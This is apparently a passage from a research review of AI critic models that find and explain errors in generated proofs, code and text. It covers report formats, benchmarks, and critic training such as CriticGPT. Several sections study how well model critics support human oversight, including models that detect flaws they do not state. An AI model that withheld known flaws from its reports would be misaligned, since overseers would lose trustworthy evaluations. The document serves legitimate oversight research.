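In a long piece of reasoning, a model may notice an error and correct it later. Suppose a new step 4 states that the speed is 72 km/h and the time 5 hours. Under the rules in *OPV* (2025), an error does not count if a later step properly corrects it, so the critic would return −1, the code for a solution without errors. The critic in *ExComm* (2026) would report both step 2, where the error occurred, and step 4, where the generator recovered. If the generator had not recovered, the critic would give "N/A" for the recovery step. A user who needs only the travel time can ignore a corrected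 error, but the wrong line must still be removed from a finished proof or manual.

### Showing that a step is false

A critic could object to step 2 by writing that the speed looks too high, but this expresses only a doubt. It could instead point out that a train travelling at 74 km/h for 2.5 hours covers 185 km, whereas this one covered 180 km. This calculation proves that the step is false, and a reader can check it in seconds.

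*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is evidence that lets a checker settle the claim by looking at a short excerpt. A witness might be a counterexample, a failing test or two passages that contradict each other. The checker can uphold the claim, reject it or leave it unresolved, and the critique is valid only if the checker upholds it. In the paper's tests, eight models set one another mathematical problems and critique one another's answers, so the generator and critic are different models, but the definition is just as useful when they are the same.

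A witness is useful because a person may be unable to certify a 50-page proof but still able to judge whether one step follows from the one before. A witness that holds up shows that the answer is wrong, but if the critic finds none, the answer has only passed a check and may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues add that there are no witnesses for some work, such as work whose evaluation is subjective.

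The reason must distinguish a false statement from an unproven one. Marro and colleagues use an "obscurity claim" for answers that a checker cannot verify with reasonable effort because steps or assumptions are missing or unclear. The witness identifies the specific gap, such as a symbol that the answer uses but never defines. This is similar to Huang and Yang's justification gap, and neither requires the critic to show that the conclusion is false. Huang and Yang concede that minor gaps are hard to define, because readers may disagree about whether an argument has a gap or is just concise.

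An error report on code can give an especially strong reason, a test case that the code fails. The code critic in *RLAC* reports a single input that should make the program fail, without an explanation or an expected output. A separate program runs the generated code and a reference solution on that input and compares the results. A mismatch can show that the code is wrong, but it doesn't identify the faulty line, so the generator still has to find the bug.

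Designers also disagree about whether the reason should include a repair. The calculation that gives 185 km complies with Huang and Yang's ban on repairs because it shows that the speed of 74 km/h is wrong without giving the right one. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to describe the correction where they could, but only with an explanation of what was wrong. In an example from their guidelines, a solution states that 48/2 = 22, and the critique "48/2=24" is unacceptable because it corrects the answer without justifying the correction. A generator that receives only a new number has no reason to prefer it to the original.

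### Error types and their uses

The types of error a critic reports depend on what the generator produces. In *CriticGEC*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for models that correct the grammar of Chinese sentences. The critic compares the original sentence with the attempted correction to identify three types of error. Undercorrection leaves an original error in place, overcorrection changes something that was already right, and miscorrection fixes a real error badly. The critic started from Qwen3-8B, so it shared a base model with the Qwen3-8B generators but not with the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 generators the team also tested.

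The critic's report is a numbered list, and each item has an analysis and a suggestion. In one training example, the generator had overlooked a missing word and needlessly replaced two phrases. The critique explains why the word belongs there and suggests adding it, then explains that both original phrases were acceptable and suggests restoring them.

| Work under review | Error types | Source |
|---|---|---|
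| Equations for word problems | Incorrect number, incorrect operator, missing operator | Paul and colleagues |
| Deductions from given rules | Invalid inference, missing link, missing implicit knowledge | Paul and colleagues |
| Moral norms for short stories | Contradiction, semantic misalignment | Paul and colleagues |
| General questions and reasoning | Arithmetic, coherence and deduction, consistency with context, veracity, redundancy, common sense | Wang and colleagues |
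| Olympiad proofs | Critical error, justification gap | Huang and Yang |
| Corrections of Chinese sentences | Undercorrection, overcorrection, miscorrection | Chang and colleagues |

Types like those in *CriticGEC* would also suit a revised train solution. If the generator changes the speed to 72 km/h but leaves the time at 4.86 hours, it has undercorrected. If it changes the distance in step 1 to 185 km to match the false speed, it has also overcorrected, because the distance was right.

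One use of a type is to send an error to the right tool. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a critic that tests each step of a proof for one error type at a time. If there are $m$ types and $e_j$ is 1 when the critic finds type $j$ in the step and 0 when it does not, the verdict on the step is

$$V=\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-e_j)$$

The step passes, with $V=1$, only if none of the tests finds an error. The list leaves out calculation errors because the model can often handle them by calling a program. A critic with this list would not be told to look for the arithmetic error in the train solution, so a calculator would have to catch it.

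Types also let developers find patterns across many reports. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), the critic examines failed answers and gives each failure a label of two to six words, such as "wrong bridge entity". Labels must not contain names or dates, so that similar failures receive the same label. Separate fields hold a definition of the failure, an explanation of the specific case, and the evidence from the model's reasoning.

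An error type is less helpful if it covers too many kinds of error. "Coherence and deduction" in the Shepherd guidelines includes contradictory steps, missing steps and summaries without a clear topic. It accounted for 63% of the errors in examples from one school mathematics collection and 88% in examples from a logic puzzle collection. Reporting only this type gives the generator very little information about how to fix the error. Wang and colleagues removed all feedback about redundancy and consistency with context from their training data because they found it unhelpful.

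### When the critic gives only a verdict

Chang and colleagues measured how much worse the generator performs without a full report. They had Qwen3-8B correct sentences, sent each attempt to a critic and allowed one revision. In one condition, the generator received the trained critic's full report. In another, it received only the same critic's verdict of correct or incorrect, with an instruction to try again if incorrect. The scores below are for the changes in the final sentence. F0.5 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision.

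| Feedback to the generator | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.73% | 11.53% | 19.03% |
| Verdict only, from the trained critic | 20.05% | 14.12% | 18.50% |
| Full report from the trained critic | 47.62% | 42.22% | 46.44% |
| Full report from untrained Qwen3-8B | 20.37% | 8.42% | 15.87% |

When given only a verdict, the generator reconsidered its work and found a few more errors, but it also made more bad changes. The full report more than doubled the score. It included suggested wording as well as the location and reason, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from understanding the error and how much from copying the suggestion. Detailed reports from the untrained critic, which was the generator's own model, left the work worse than no report at all.

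A vague report can make a generator discard good work. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 Nano used the right strategy on a competition problem but counted one case twice in its last step. After receiving a critique that the final answer was wrong and that it should try a different counting approach, the model abandoned the strategy and made a new error. With a critique that confirmed steps 1 to 4, explained the double counting in step 5 and included an instruction to subtract 1, it kept the first four steps and reached the right answer. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, but it suggests that a report should also identify what is correct. Huang and Yang's critic does this by writing a log that covers every step, with a brief justification for each correct one.

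A critic that judges only the final answer can also miss an error entirely. Suppose the train solution keeps the speed of 74 km/h but miscalculates 360/74 as 5. The final answer is now right, so the critic will pass a solution with two mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) therefore has the critic record whether any step contains a genuine error and the number of the first such step, and tells it that a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

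### When the critic has to fill every field

A fixed format can force a critic to report an error it has not found. The biography critic in *RLAC* must name exactly one sentence with a factual error, even if the biography has none. The same rule makes it leave out errors when there are several. In the Einstein example, sentence 1 credits Einstein with discovering the photoelectric effect, which he explained but did not discover, and the critic cannot also report this error.

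By the sixteenth round of training, about 60% of the errors this critic reported were false alarms. For a version of the critic that received no training, the figure rose to about 81%. The format only partly explains these false alarms, because the finished biographies still contained three to five wrong facts on average, so there was usually a real error to report. *RLAC* can tolerate false alarms because an outside check rejects them before they affect the generator's reward, but a setup in which the critic reports directly to the generator has no such check.

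McAleese and colleagues use a search procedure to force CriticGPT to fill a field. The procedure repeatedly inserts the marker that opens a new quotation, so the critic has to choose another passage and comment on it. These forced comments are useful only because the procedure can discard them afterwards. It produces 28 critiques and selects one using a quality score plus an adjustable bonus for each quoted passage.

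A critic that must choose from a fixed list of error types can't accurately describe an error that fits none of them. The *REFINER* list for word problems has no type for a calculation error, since its trained generators write only the equation and a program can work out the value. A critic restricted to that list could describe the calculation error in the train solution only as an incorrect number or operator. The generator might then change the 180 or the 2.5, which were right, or multiply where it had correctly divided.

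Designers can avoid much of this by allowing empty fields. Paul and colleagues made the position and hint optional, and their critic writes "No hint" when it finds nothing wrong. The critic in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* may return an empty list if it cannot identify a clear failure, even though it is given a reference answer that shows the generator was wrong. A code such as −1 is less flexible because it means every step is correct. A critic that detects that the train's time is wrong but can't find the faulty step needs a way to report the error and leave the location blank.

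## How accurately models locate and classify errors

A critic can fill in every field of an error report and still name the wrong step. To measure how often this happens, researchers give critics work in which experts have already marked the errors, then compare the critics' locations with the experts'. The result depends partly on how close a critic's location must be to the expert's to count as correct.

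### Scoring a location and a type

For work divided into steps, most benchmarks count a critic's answer as correct only if it identifies the first wrong step. *FaithSieve* (2026) reports this exact accuracy alongside a weaker binary accuracy, which requires only the right verdict on the whole proof. A critic that reports step 3 of the train solution as the first error, instead of step 2, is correct only on the binary measure.

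The first error in a long proof may be trivial, such as a wrong symbol, while a later one invalidates the argument. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts read each proof to the end and mark the first fatal error separately from errors that a small correction would fix.

Researchers can also score every step. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports precision and recall over the individual steps of the proofs in *Hard2Verify*. This scoring also counts steps that depend on an error as wrong, so a critic can score well without finding the original error. Suppose step 3 of a ten-step proof contains the original error and every later step depends on it, so eight steps are wrong. A critic that lists only steps 5 to 10 has a precision of 100% and a recall of 75%, although it missed step 3.

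When the critic quotes a passage to locate an error, requiring it to match the expert's passage exactly is too strict, so the score can measure overlap instead. One common formula divides the number of words the two passages share by the number of words that appear in either. If an expert marks "Its speed is 74 km/h" and the critic quotes "74 km/h", the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would count this as a miss, even though the critic quoted exactly the part that is wrong.

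For code, a scorer may accept any location within a few lines of the marked one, since a bug and its symptom are often close together. The allowance has to be small compared with the program. If it is three lines on either side, seven lines count as correct, and a random guess in a 20-line function would succeed about a third of the time.

A critic's label for an error's type can usually be marked right or wrong, but the overall percentage correct can mislead if one type dominates. On Shepherd's logic puzzle examples, a critic could be right most of the time by always answering "coherence and deduction". Scoring each type separately shows that such a critic gets every other type wrong.

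### Why the test needs sound work as well

If a test contains only flawed solutions or only correct ones, a useless critic that always gives the same verdict can get a perfect score. A lopsided mixture is nearly as bad. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) chose solutions of which about 85% had wrong answers. They calculated that calling every answer wrong would score 78 out of 100 on their measure of verdicts, higher than many of the models they tested.

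The usual remedy is to measure accuracy on flawed and sound solutions separately and combine the two with a harmonic mean. If $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic finds the exact step, and $b$ is the share of sound solutions it clears, the score is

$$F=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A critic that finds the exact step containing the error in 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.9/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72, which papers usually report as 72. Some papers call this score F1, but it differs from the F1 of precision and recall used for Song's experiments, so the name "balanced score" avoids confusion.

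The ordinary average of 60% and 90% is 75%, so the choice of mean makes little difference for this critic. It matters a great deal for a critic that almost never objects. On the first-error task in *Hard2Verify*, Llama-3.3-70B had an ordinary average of 49.4 but a balanced score of 2.5. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of error-free solutions and found the first error in about 1% of flawed ones.

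### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

Tyen and colleagues wanted to know whether models failed at self-correction because they could not find their mistakes or because they could not fix them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, and published them as BIG-Bench Mistake. In one solution, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step. Human annotators, who needed no expertise, agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistakes were.

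Models from 2023 did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, located the mistake exactly, or correctly reported that there was none, in 39.8% of cases when it read the whole solution at once. Asking it about one step at a time raised this to 52.9%. GPT-3.5-Turbo never exceeded 15%. Asking about every step also gave the models more chances to object to a solution without mistakes, and their accuracy on such solutions fell.

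To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues cut off each flawed solution just before the first mistake and had PaLM 2 write that step again. They sampled up to eight new versions, stopping when one differed from the original, and then let the model finish. Between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers became right, depending on the puzzle. When they cut the solutions at a random place instead, 5% to 22% became right. Knowing the location helped considerably, but most wrong answers stayed wrong on every type of puzzle. PaLM 2 received no explanation of the mistake, so the experiment shows the value of the location alone.

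Training in long reasoning has since changed the first half of this result. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested newer models on the same solutions. The table compares GPT-4, reading whole solutions, with OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Puzzle | Average steps | GPT-4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 44.0% | 91.0% |
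| Tracking swapped objects | 5.4 | 62.3% | 92.0% |
| Deducing an order from clues | 8.3 | 40.7% | 82.7% |
| Sorting words | 11.7 | 35.0% | 64.3% |
| Closing nested brackets | 24.5 | 17.1% | 88.7% |

Two versions of one small model, Qwen3-30B, show the effect of reasoning training most clearly. In word sorting, the version trained to reason at length located 50.8% of mistakes, while the other located 2.8%. In arithmetic, both located about 76%. The solutions had been public since 2023, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them.

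### ProcessBench and trained step scorers

Results on simple puzzles are weak evidence of how well models find errors in mathematics that experts find hard to check. *CriticBench* (Lin et al., 2024) tested criticism and correction on a range of reasoning tasks but did not mark individual steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) marked the earliest error in 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school exercises to Olympiad questions. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Three of up to five experts had to agree on each label, and the team discarded the solutions that did not meet this requirement, about 30% of the total. The remaining cases may therefore be clearer than average.

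In the first results, from December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had an average balanced score of 87.9, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. GPT-4o was weak on both flawed and sound solutions. On the hardest of the four collections, it found the exact step where the error occurred in 45.2% of flawed solutions and correctly accepted only 65.6% of sound ones.

Zheng and colleagues also tested process reward models, which score each step instead of writing a criticism. These models did worse than the best prompted critics. Math-Shepherd, for example, scored 31.5. Its developers had labelled each training step by estimating how likely it was to lead to the right final answer, which rewards false steps that still lead there. Experts found such steps in 51.8% of the right-answer solutions in the hardest collection of problems, compared with 3.5% in the easiest.

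The comparison favours prompting partly because the best prompted critics were much larger. At 7 billion parameters, good training labels helped far more than the ability to write an explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 when prompted as a critic and 56.5 when Zheng and colleagues trained it as a step scorer on human labels.

### Frontier models on long proofs and code

Scores on ProcessBench did not hold up on solutions from stronger models. A 72-billion-parameter model that scores individual steps got 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify* (October 2025), which uses 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. When asked directly for the first wrong step, GPT-5 scored 69.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 39.3. Weaker critics failed mainly by marking nearly every step as correct.

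Kong and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026 on 888 proofs at university and doctoral level. They scored each verdict twice. The second score counted a rejection only if the location and reason the critic gave also matched the expert's notes closely enough. Another model judged this, and it agreed with experts 96.7% of the time.

| Critic | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected with matching location and reason |
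|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Even the best of these critics failed to adequately explain the error in more than 40% of the flawed proofs. However, the proofs were harder than a random sample because the team had kept those on which repeated checks by a smaller model disagreed.

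The evidence is more limited for research-level mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that an ordinary critic, reading each proof as a whole, identified the errors in eight of ten invalid proofs. With ten proofs, the 95% confidence interval for this success rate is about 44% to 97%.

Critics of hardware code made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct programs more often than they accepted faulty ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models in November 2026 on 114 circuit designs, each with one correct and one faulty program. The critic saw the specification and one program, which it could not run. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 97.4% of programs correctly. GPT-5.4 missed 3.5% of the faulty programs but rejected 28.9% of the correct ones, and GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Together, the 12 models rejected correct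 programs 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times.

Several differences could explain the contrast with proofs. Most of the faulty programs came from older Qwen2.5-Coder models, whose bugs may be easier to notice than gaps in a strong generator's proofs. The programs were also short (6 to 134 lines). Finally, the prompt warned critics not to assume that valid-looking code works, which may have made them more likely to flag errors.

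The order of the fields mattered too. Mahmud first had critics write the verdict before the reason, and in 15 responses the explanation contradicted the verdict. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of eight percentage points in the three models tested separately for this effect. Telling the critics to trace the logic step by step did not help if the verdict still came first.

More reasoning improved critics of proofs as well. On *Hard2Verify*, gpt-oss-120B's balanced score on individual steps rose from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over several short reviews by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped. Mahmud also found that majority voting barely helped with hardware code, where 93% to 94% of programs received the same verdict in all five attempts.

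### Right verdicts with wrong locations or reasons

A critic can reject a flawed proof because of an imaginary error and still have its verdict scored as correct. In Kong and colleagues' results, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked a matching location and reason, compared with only about 8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, though Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer flawed proofs.

In *Hard2Verify*, when GPT-5 judged every step, its judgments gave a balanced score of 89.5 for whether the solution contained an error and 75.7 for which step contained the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 and 62.8. These critics are therefore more reliable for deciding whether to accept a solution than for finding where to repair it.

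The reasons models gave were more reliable for hardware code. Mahmud checked 1,309 correct detections with the help of other models and found that 94% identified the real defect. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of faulty programs but explained only 41% correctly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected one program with a faulty reset, but they attributed the fault to valid syntax and did not mention the reset.

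A model that knows the right answer may still not find where a solution went wrong. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a reference solution along with a student's flawed one, and they still struggled to find the first wrong step. They found it much more easily when given a corrected version of the student's own solution. A reference solution may take a different approach, so its steps may not match the student's, while a corrected version differs mainly where the student made a mistake.

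### How accuracy varies with the error and the length

Omissions are especially hard to detect. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write pairs of answers, one sound and one with a planted fault, and asked seven models to choose the better one. The fault could be an invented fact, a reversed inference, an exaggerated claim or an omitted qualification. On 245 difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 89.7% of the time overall but only 59.2% of the time when the fault was an omission (guessing would give 50%). The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher on omissions, at 70.5%, but lower overall.

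These models compared two answers, which should make an omission easier to notice because the missing qualification appears in the other answer. A critic reading a single text has no second answer to compare it with. Song's reviewers of single documents had similar trouble with errors of fit, which often are not visible in the work itself.

The same experiment shows that a model that is good at detecting one kind of error may not be good at detecting another. Across the seven models, the ranking for omissions was almost the reverse of the ranking for invented facts, with a correlation of −0.86. Li and colleagues measured whether models detected each type of error, which is easier than naming the type. Zheng and colleagues did not label errors by type, because they considered it impractical to sort mathematical errors into categories.

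The effect of length is harder to isolate, because longer solutions usually belong to harder problems. On ProcessBench, Llama-3.3-70B found the exact step containing the error in 72.5% of flawed solutions to school exercises, but in only 28.2% of those to the hardest collection of problems. The average length of flawed solutions rose only from 5.3 to 8.6 steps between the two sets, so the difficulty of the mathematics probably explains most of the decline. In the puzzles, GPT-4 did worst on the longest solutions, but o3 did better on bracket solutions of about 25 steps than on word sorting solutions of about 12, which suggests that for a strong critic the kind of checking can matter more than the number of steps.

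### A model's own outputs and other models' outputs

Most of these figures describe critics reading other models' work. The solutions in BIG-Bench Mistake all came from PaLM 2, so o3's high scores don't measure how well it finds its own mistakes. PaLM 2 itself gave the right location in 17% to 25% of cases, but Tyen and colleagues warn that their method of selecting its solutions probably biases that result. None of Mahmud's 12 critics belonged to the Qwen family, which wrote most of the faulty programs. In ProcessBench, some models both wrote solutions and served as critics, but their scores combine results on their own solutions with results on other models' solutions.

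*Hard2Verify* is more informative because the three models that generated its solutions also reviewed their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other models'. Gemini may have been lenient towards its own work, or its errors may have been harder to notice, since GPT-5 also caught a smaller share of errors in Gemini's solutions than in the others. GPT-5 showed no similar drop on its own solutions.

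The benchmark's developers also found that models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly, and took this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a critic that marks every step as correct would be right as often as the generator without detecting any errors.

### Inserted and natural errors

Researchers often insert errors themselves so that they know the locations without paying experts to find them. Mahmud compared inserted errors with bugs that language models had produced in the same 42 circuit designs. Each inserted error changed one operation or value, such as a comparison or a number that was off by one. The critics missed 1.8% of the inserted errors and 5.6% of the models' bugs, and they rejected correct versions about as often in both cases. Mahmud suggests that an inserted change stands out, whereas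 a model's own bug is in code written to look right.

Natural errors can be easier to locate than inserted ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested whether models could trace a fault in a data pipeline, a chain of programs that prepares data, to its cause. GPT-5 ranked the right cause first for 43% of inserted faults and 70% of natural ones. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both kinds, but there were only ten natural faults. Almost all of these were logic mistakes that produced no error message, while the inserted faults came from entirely different categories. A benchmark of inserted errors may therefore rank critics correctly but poorly estimate how many errors they will find in practice.

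Natural test cases can also be mislabeled. Mahmud found six programs labeled buggy that had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Before their removal, these programs accounted for half of all apparent misses.

Inserted errors can also closely match natural ones and still have a different effect in training. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), a program inserted errors into multiplications and reproduced nearly all of a model's own errors word for word, but training on these examples failed to teach the model to correct itself.

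### Errors that a model registers without reporting

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp difference between inserted and natural errors inside a model's reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before its final answer. The researchers inserted an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the thinking and let the model continue. In three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, the thinking reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right in 55% to 78% of school mathematics problems. The models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question at the answering stage, so the model probably had not simply solved the problem again.

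When the same models made natural errors in their thinking, without any interference, their final answers were right in only about 7% to 11% of cases. Part of the gap in recovery between inserted and natural errors must come from the choice of problems, because the researchers inserted errors into problems the models could mostly solve, while natural errors occur on problems the models find difficult.

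To see how a model registers an inserted error, Phan and colleagues recorded its activations as it wrote correct final answers. As in Tsui's experiment, the difference between two averages gives a direction, here from sound thinking to thinking with an inserted error:

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\left(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{error}}(q)-h^{(\ell)}_{\text{sound}}(q)\right)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}(q)$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the model's answer to question $q$, and $N$ is the number of questions, 1,000. The researchers call the result a critique vector. The words it makes more likely include "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of run almost perfectly from their activations, though both ended in correct answers.

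Adding the vector to a model's activations improved its performance on several error-detection tasks, and subtracting it made performance worse. This suggests that a critic may sometimes have an internal signal of an error that it doesn't report. But the vector comes only from arithmetic errors inserted into problems the models could solve, and strengthening the signal may help little when the model has no internal signal of the error.

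## Critics trained from the generator's own checkpoint

If a model can detect errors without reporting them, training it as a critic might teach it to report more of them. A critic trained from the generator's checkpoint starts with what the generator had learned by then, so its training can focus on finding and explaining errors. Developers still have to decide what counts as a good critique, and their criteria have changed considerably since 2022.

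### One model for every task

Saunders and colleagues trained each of their models on several related tasks. The model answered questions about passages, usually with a short summary. It also learned to predict whether an answer has flaws, to criticise the answer, to judge whether a critique is valid and helpful, and to revise the answer. In one example, the passage is about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, the critique is that it should mention the video game, and the revision adds this.

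Paid contractors produced the training examples in three rounds. They first wrote answers, which the team used to train a model. They then criticised that model's answers, and finally they judged critiques written by a model. For the summaries alone, they produced about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of critiques. The team trained the model to imitate all of these examples, raising the probability of the words the contractors had written.

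Because every task uses the same weights, the critic has learned everything the generator has. It may still fail to use that knowledge when it writes a critique, and some critiques are harder to write than the answers they assess.

Saunders and colleagues trained five models of increasing capability to see whether a model's ability to criticize its own answers keeps up as those answers improve. A better model is a better critic, but its answers also have fewer and subtler flaws. Fewer than 15% of answers from the weakest models had no flaws that contractors could find, compared with more than 30% of those from the best. Even so, the larger models wrote a helpful critique for a greater share of their own flawed summaries. This trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, and the researchers had no strong reason to consider it fundamental. Human critiques were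 still helpful considerably more often than the best model's.

Human reviewers found 45% of the planted flaws with the best model's help and 27% without it. To check whether the reviewers were also accepting more bad critiques, the people who had planted the flaws judged the critiques without relying on the model. They considered 71% valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they did not, so the additional critiques were about as sound as the rest. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help.

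People had written the summaries with planted flaws, so that result doesn't measure self-criticism. In another part of the experiment, reviewers criticised 54% of the summaries the critic itself had written when they worked without help, and 78% with help. This is closer to the setup this report covers, but no one had a list of the real flaws in these summaries, and some of the extra criticism may have been mistaken or trivial.

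### The gap between detecting a flaw and stating it

A model may correctly predict that a summary has flaws but write a critique that misses them. To find out how much a model can detect but does not state, Saunders and colleagues compared its abilities to generate, discriminate and critique by the quality of the answers each one yields.

The experimenters measure generating by the average quality of a single answer. To measure discriminating, they keep whichever of two answers by the model it rates less likely to have flaws. To measure critiquing, they have the model criticise both answers, and a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is. The experimenters then keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

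Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time. Perfect selection between two independent answers would score 84%, because at least one of them will be right that often. If selection by the model's predictions scores 76% and selection by its critiques scores 70%, discriminating exceeds generating by 16 points and critiquing exceeds it by 10. The 6-point gap between discriminating and critiquing represents information about quality that is present in the model's predictions but missing from its critiques. People have a similar gap when they can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph but can't explain how.

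Selecting an answer by either discriminating or critiquing worked better than taking a single answer, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, discriminating worked better than critiquing, and the gap stayed about the same as the models grew. Larger models wrote better critiques, but they did not get better at stating what they could detect. Discriminating also worked better for satisfying a logical formula, while critiquing worked better for addition and reading comprehension questions.

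The gap matters if people use a model's critiques to decide which of its answers to reward. They may miss a flaw that the model detects but never states, and training could then favour answers that contain it. Saunders and colleagues call this part of their argument highly speculative, but it is why they consider closing the gap a more ambitious goal than producing helpful critiques.

A positive gap does not prove that the model identified a particular flaw. On summaries, for example, it might instead recognise the writing style of a contractor whose answers often have flaws. The comparison also favours critiquing in one respect, because a person discards invalid critiques but nobody corrects the model's predictions. The team suspects this is why critiquing did better on some of the simpler tasks.

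Another limit of the study is that contractors agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful. Because the critic learned by imitating contractors, it was unlikely to write a critique that none of them would have written. A model may also be unable to put some flaws in harder work into words.

### Inserted bugs and human ratings

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to go beyond imitation with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. CriticGPT and ChatGPT shared a starting checkpoint, as did their reward models, but CriticGPT's further training used less computation.

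Rating critiques is difficult when nobody knows what is wrong with the code. Raters may miss the same bugs as the critic or be unable to check an obscure claim, and many answers have no serious bug. The team therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. The contractors also had access to a critic and were told to check that it missed the new bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this instruction, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

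The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated on seven-point scales whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, and whether it contained trivial or invented ones. The contractor also rated each critique's overall quality.

A reward model learned from these overall ratings to predict how contractors would rank critiques. In the last stage, the critic wrote new critiques, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the critic's weights to make high-scoring critiques more likely. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in the team's automated tests, probably because contractors disagreed more often when they had no known bug to refer to, which made the reward model less accurate.

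On natural errors in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. On inserted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower score mainly to shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They expect that some people could beat the models.

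The team also trained critics of several sizes to estimate how much the special training helped. Extending the trend for ordinary ChatGPT models, they calculated that such a model would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT. (Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to inserted bugs, the kind that dominated CriticGPT's training.

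Without the search procedure that the team later added, CriticGPT could be less thorough than the production version of ChatGPT on natural errors, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The production version had also received more training. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural errors than a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar time, so practice on inserted bugs did carry over to natural ones.

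A person had also already found the natural errors in this test, so the 63% preference is weak evidence about errors that people overlook. In a more informative check, the team ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When other contractors re-rated answers from the "flawless" group without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. Some of the difference may come from the critic selecting answers that were more likely to have problems, which is also useful.

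Contractors also wrote reviews starting from CriticGPT's comments. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added one of their own. Other contractors preferred these joint reviews to unaided human reviews in 60% of comparisons. The joint reviews were more thorough than those by people alone. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own reviews but included fewer trivial or invented problems. The contractors seem to have helped mainly by removing bad comments.

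McAleese and colleagues studied the gap between discriminating and critiquing by training separate discriminator models to predict whether code contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A critic can evidently find errors that a trained discriminator misses, so the discriminator's score is a poor measure of the errors the model could report.

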